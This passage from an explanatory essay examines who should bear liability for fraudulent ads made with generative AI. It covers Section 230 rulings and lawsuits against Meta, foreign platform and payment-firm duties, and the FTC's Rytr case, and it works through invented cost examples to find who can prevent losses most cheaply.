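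Seeborg nevertheless dismissed *Bouck* in June under a federal statute that bars this kind of state-law class action over securities. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false statements that led people to buy shares, the suit was really about securities fraud. Someone who bought a heated robe could still use his reasoning from March, because a robe is not a security and the June ruling would not apply.

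To hold the platform answerable, a robe buyer would also have to show that it contributed to the falsehood. If Advantage+ only brightens a picture of a robe that doesn't exist, the lie is still the seller's. If it adds, without being told, that the robe "stays warm for twelve hours", the platform has made a false claim of its own. Most buyers can't tell which has happened, because the seller and the platform hold the record of who wrote what.

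A buyer would also find it harder to prove that the platform knew of the fraud. Seeborg wrote of the investment advertisements that "even a cursory look would warrant suspicion", and he rejected Meta's reply that software had reviewed them. Goldman criticizes him for not examining when a company counts as knowing what its software has processed. A cursory look at a picture of a woman in a robe would reveal nothing suspicious, so a buyer would have to rely on complaints, a fake address or the seller's earlier bans as evidence.

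A plaintiff must still prove negligence, fraud or some other wrong after a company loses Section 230 protection. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers who analyzed *Bouck*, argue that Judge Seeborg could have stopped at finding that Meta contributed to the advertisements, without suggesting that it created them. Contributing to a fraudulent advertisement resembles aiding someone else's fraud, whereas a company that creates one may be directly liable for its false claims.

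### The suits against Meta

The lawsuit that users Groschen and Calise began in 2021 is now back in the Ninth Circuit. Another plaintiff, Bohl, paid for a cuckoo clock themed on *The Nightmare Before Christmas* and considered the one that arrived inferior, according to Goldman's *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*.

Meta says in Facebook's terms that it will "take appropriate action" against harmful content, and in its community standards that it removes content that defrauds people. In September 2025 Judge Jeffrey White ruled that these statements could be binding promises, and that Meta could have broken them if, as alleged, it courted scammers and told staff to ignore them. He also refused to enforce the clause that limits Meta's liability to users. Meta then got permission to appeal before trial.

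Meta argues that the standards bind users, that the terms describe aspirations, and that a free service may reasonably limit its liability, according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. Seeborg read the terms much the same way in *Bouck*, so two judges of the same court have disagreed about nearly identical arguments. The users responded in July 2026, and consumer groups supported them in August with NCLC's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026). In September Meta replied that it had never promised the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

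If the users win, the effect may be short-lived, because Meta could rewrite its terms to promise less. Goldman also objects that "appropriate" has no clear meaning. Facebook removed the advertiser that cheated Calise, but the advertiser came back under another name, and it isn't obvious what more Facebook had promised to do.

Three public or nonprofit plaintiffs sued in 2026, and they rely more on consumer protection law than on users' contracts. Consumer Federation of America (2026) announced its suit on April 21, on behalf of itself and Facebook users in Washington, D.C. It accuses Meta of misleading them about Facebook's safety. In June, Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Winters, Meta argues that users agreed in the terms of service not to sue there and that Section 230 protects it. The federation opposed the motion in July.

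In its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), filed on May 11, Santa Clara County, California, accuses Meta of lying about its own efforts, for example by promising to remove violating content as soon as it became aware of it, and of helping to make the advertisements. The county says that more than a million advertisers used Meta's generative tools to produce over 15 million advertisements in one month of 2024, and that Meta's terms warn that the output may be misleading and disclaim liability for it while asserting ownership rights over it. The county wants an injunction, restitution and civil penalties.

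On October 22, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over fraudulent advertisements, filing in Providence County Superior Court under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* lists the services that the state considers participation in the fraud: help with design, selection of audiences, targeting, optimization and delivery. Under the reasoning in *Suddeth*, only the help with design would clearly fall outside Section 230. One advertisement the state cites promoted a product that would supposedly reverse Alzheimer's within 45 days. Stanciuc's *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta's Ad Library held over 2,000 versions of it. The state seeks penalties, refunds for consumers, the return of Meta's profits from the advertisements and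 a court-appointed monitor.

Meta called the Rhode Island suit "unfounded" and promised to fight it, according to *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026). Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the attorney general had refused to discuss what the company does to protect people. The Santa Clara and Rhode Island cases are at an early stage, and both rely heavily on the internal documents that Reuters reported.

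The claim that Meta lied about its own conduct may be the safest from a Section 230 defense, since Meta made those statements itself. In 2024 a judge in the same Washington court refused to let Section 230 block claims that Meta had deceptively withheld information about harm to children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Section 230 Claim Fails in Bid to Escape Kids Harm Case* (2024). But a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe, though the judge allowed the plaintiffs to try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

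### Duties on platforms and payment firms

The INFORM Consumers Act, an American federal law in force since June 2023, requires online marketplaces to verify the identity, bank account and tax number of any seller with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year. The invented robe seller, with 1,000 orders, would be covered on TikTok Shop. The law doesn't apply when a Facebook advertisement sends buyers to an independent shop.

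Other governments have written broader duties into statute.

| | Platforms | Payment firms |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The Digital Services Act protects a platform that doesn't know of illegal content, or that removes it promptly on finding out. Marketplaces must identify their traders, and the largest platforms must reduce systemic risks. | Lawmakers provisionally agreed new rules in November 2025. Platforms that leave reported fraud online would have to reimburse payment firms that refunded the victims. |
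| UK | The Online Safety Act gives the largest services a duty to keep out fraudulent paid advertisements. It depends on a register and a code from the regulator, Ofcom. | Since October 2024 banks must refund most victims of bank-transfer fraud, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. |
| Australia | A 2025 law, the Scams Prevention Framework, requires reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of about A$50 million or more. It binds a sector once a minister designates it. | The same law can cover banks, and victims can seek compensation from firms that failed in their duties. |
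| Singapore | The Online Criminal Harms Act lets the authorities order platforms to act against scams. Its codes require designated services to verify risky sellers and advertisers. | Since December 2024 banks, and then telecom companies, must cover certain phishing losses if they neglected their duties. |

The EU's rule on knowledge is close to what Judge Nelson wants for the United States. A shopper who reports the robe advertisement gives the platform knowledge of it, and the platform then loses its protection if it does nothing. The rule helps later buyers more than the one who complained.

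The payment rules were mostly written for other frauds. Singapore's scheme covers phishing, so a shopper who chose to pay for a nonexistent robe has no claim under it. The British refund scheme covers purchase fraud, but only for transfers between UK accounts, and it excludes ordinary disputes with a genuine seller. A bank may therefore have to decide whether a seller who sent a thin robe was dishonest or just sold a poor product.

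Buyers who pay by card depend mainly on chargebacks. American law also lets credit card holders dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. In Britain a credit card company is jointly liable with the seller, but only for items costing more than £100, so Justyne Gough's £40 dress from Mabel & Daisy would not have qualified even if she had used a credit card.

A chargeback normally takes the money from the seller's account. If the seller has emptied it, the payment firm that signed the seller up usually bears the loss. This gives the payment firm, but not the advertising platform, a reason to check new shops and hold back some of their takings. The EU's provisional rule would pass part of the cost to platforms, though the refund right it builds on is meant mainly for customers deceived by criminals impersonating their bank or payment provider.

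### The FTC's case against Rytr

The clearest attempt to hold the company behind a generation tool responsible was the FTC's September 2024 complaint against Rytr, a writing assistant. Rytr offered dozens of kinds of text, including one labeled "Testimonial & Review", which produced a finished review from a few words. In one of the complaint's examples, a user who entered little more than "dog shampoo" got a review in the voice of an owner whose dog smelled better and shed less. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced hundreds of reviews and a few had produced tens of thousands.

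The FTC argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive, not that it had deceived anyone itself. Liability for supplying the means to deceive is an old theory in American trade law. In 1922 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against a manufacturer that sold misleadingly labeled underwear to shops. The labels fooled the shops' customers, though not the shops themselves. The FTC also alleged that Rytr's review service was unfair, because it was likely to harm consumers and had little or no legitimate value.

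Rytr settled without admitting wrongdoing. The order, made final in December 2024, imposed no fine but barred the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted as doing so.

The FTC's commissioners had split three to two on the Rytr order. The dissenters, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected that a tool for drafting reviews has honest uses, such as helping a real customer write. They also saw no adequate evidence that Rytr knew of deception or that its drafts had harmed buyers. Ferguson warned against treating a tool as illegal because someone might use it for fraud. He later became the agency's chairman, and on December 22, 2025 the FTC set the order aside, finding that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The case is therefore weak support for using the same theory against another tool.

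The underwear's label was false when it left the factory, whoever bought it, whereas a drafted review is false only if its user didn't have the experience described. However, Rytr's tool invented the details, so a customer with a clean dog could have used the draft honestly only by deleting whatever hadn't happened, such as the reduced shedding.

### The argument for making providers pay

The case for holding model providers and tool makers responsible begins with foreseeable misuse. They clearly foresee fraud, since their own policies ban it and OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on scammers they have caught. But a printer or a phone company can also foresee that some customers will commit fraud. Courts usually look for something closer to a reason to suspect a particular customer before they hold one person liable for another's crime.

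The argument also depends on the provider being able to prevent the harm. Providers reply that they know nothing about the goods. That is a good reply when someone asks for an ordinary picture of a robe, but a poor one when a tool makes up a customer's experience or one account presents the same widow as the owner of three shops. In those cases the evidence is in the request or the account, so the provider does not need to know about the goods.

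Providers also argue that fraudsters can switch to cheap substitutes, so refusing them adds to a company's costs and saves buyers almost nothing. This argument is weaker if the law covers every commercial provider, because switching gets harder, but fraudsters could still use open-weight models and stolen pictures. The argument also concerns only how much liability would achieve. The availability of substitutes doesn't excuse a company that knowingly helps a fraudster.

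The last premise is that those who profit from fraud should pay for it. In the robe example, the provider earned $80, or 0.2% of the $40,000 that buyers lost, while the platform earned $22,000. Repaying the full loss would cost the provider 500 times what it earned. If each paid only in proportion to its earnings, the platform should pay about 275 times as much as the provider. The gap is smaller for an avatar service that charges a few hundred dollars a month, but the platform still earns more.

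Strict liability would also mean higher prices and more refusals for the users of a general-purpose tool, most of whom are honest. This objection is strong for a chatbot that people use for homework and letters, but weaker for a feature that writes customer testimonials.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Economists and lawyers often resolve such disputes by asking who could have avoided the loss at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If the party that could have avoided the loss most cheaply has to pay for it, that party has a reason to take the precaution, and nobody wastes money on a more expensive one.

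Shoppers could be answerable for the harm, since a quick search exposes many ghost stores. If a check takes one minute, always works, and the shopper's time is worth $15 an hour, each check costs 25 cents. For a $50 robe, checking every order is worthwhile only if more than one order in 200 is fraudulent. Real checks sometimes fail, and a shopper who spots a fake store protects only one order, while a platform that spots it could protect a thousand.

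For companies, the cost of saving one dollar of buyers' money is roughly

customers checked × cost per check / (fraudsters × loss caused by each × share of that loss really prevented)

Substitutes affect the last factor. In the following invented example, each company has 100 fraudulent customers, who cost buyers $40,000 apiece, and spends $20 on checking each of its customers.

| Company | Customers checked | Loss really prevented | Cost per dollar saved |
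|---|---|---|---|
| General model provider | 1,000,000 | 5% | $100 |
| Avatar advertisement service | 10,000 | 20% | $0.25 |
| Platform with its own generator | 10,000 | 60% | $0.08 |

Blanket liability would make little sense for a general AI provider, because it has to check the most people and nearly all the fraudsters can go elsewhere. A narrower duty, such as acting on a platform's specific warning or not inventing a customer's experience, would be far less of a burden. The law could then hold the provider responsible for ignoring a warning, much as the EU treats a platform that ignores a report.

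An avatar advertising service knows that its customers are advertising and can read their scripts. It is well placed to stop a generated woman from claiming that she has worn a robe for a month, but it can't easily find out whether the robe exists. The principle that responsibility should fall on those well placed to prevent a harm suggests making the service answer for false endorsements and for customers it had reason to suspect, and leaving undelivered goods to others. Rytr's review feature was more like this kind of service than like a general model.

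A platform with its own generative AI tool can see the advertiser's account, payments, earlier bans and complaints. It can also cut the seller off from buyers, which an outside model provider cannot do. If its tool wrote part of a false ad or listing, the platform can compare that text with what the seller supplied. The platform can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost, though a marketplace that also tracks deliveries is better placed to do so than an advertising platform that doesn't.

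How much a platform must pay also affects what it does. Let *R* be the advertising revenue from a seller and *L* what the platform pays if the seller turns out to be a fraudster. Blocking an honest seller costs the platform *R*, and letting a fraudster through costs it *L* − *R*. If it counts only its own money, the earlier rule for blocking becomes

*p* > *R* / *L*

If *R* were $22,000 and a court made the platform repay only that revenue, the threshold for blocking a seller would be a 100% chance of fraud, so the platform would gain nothing by blocking a seller it merely suspected. If it had to repay the buyers' full $40,000, it would block sellers whose chance of being fraudulent was above 55%. Penalties that doubled that amount to $80,000 would lower the threshold to 28%, and most sellers just above it would be honest.
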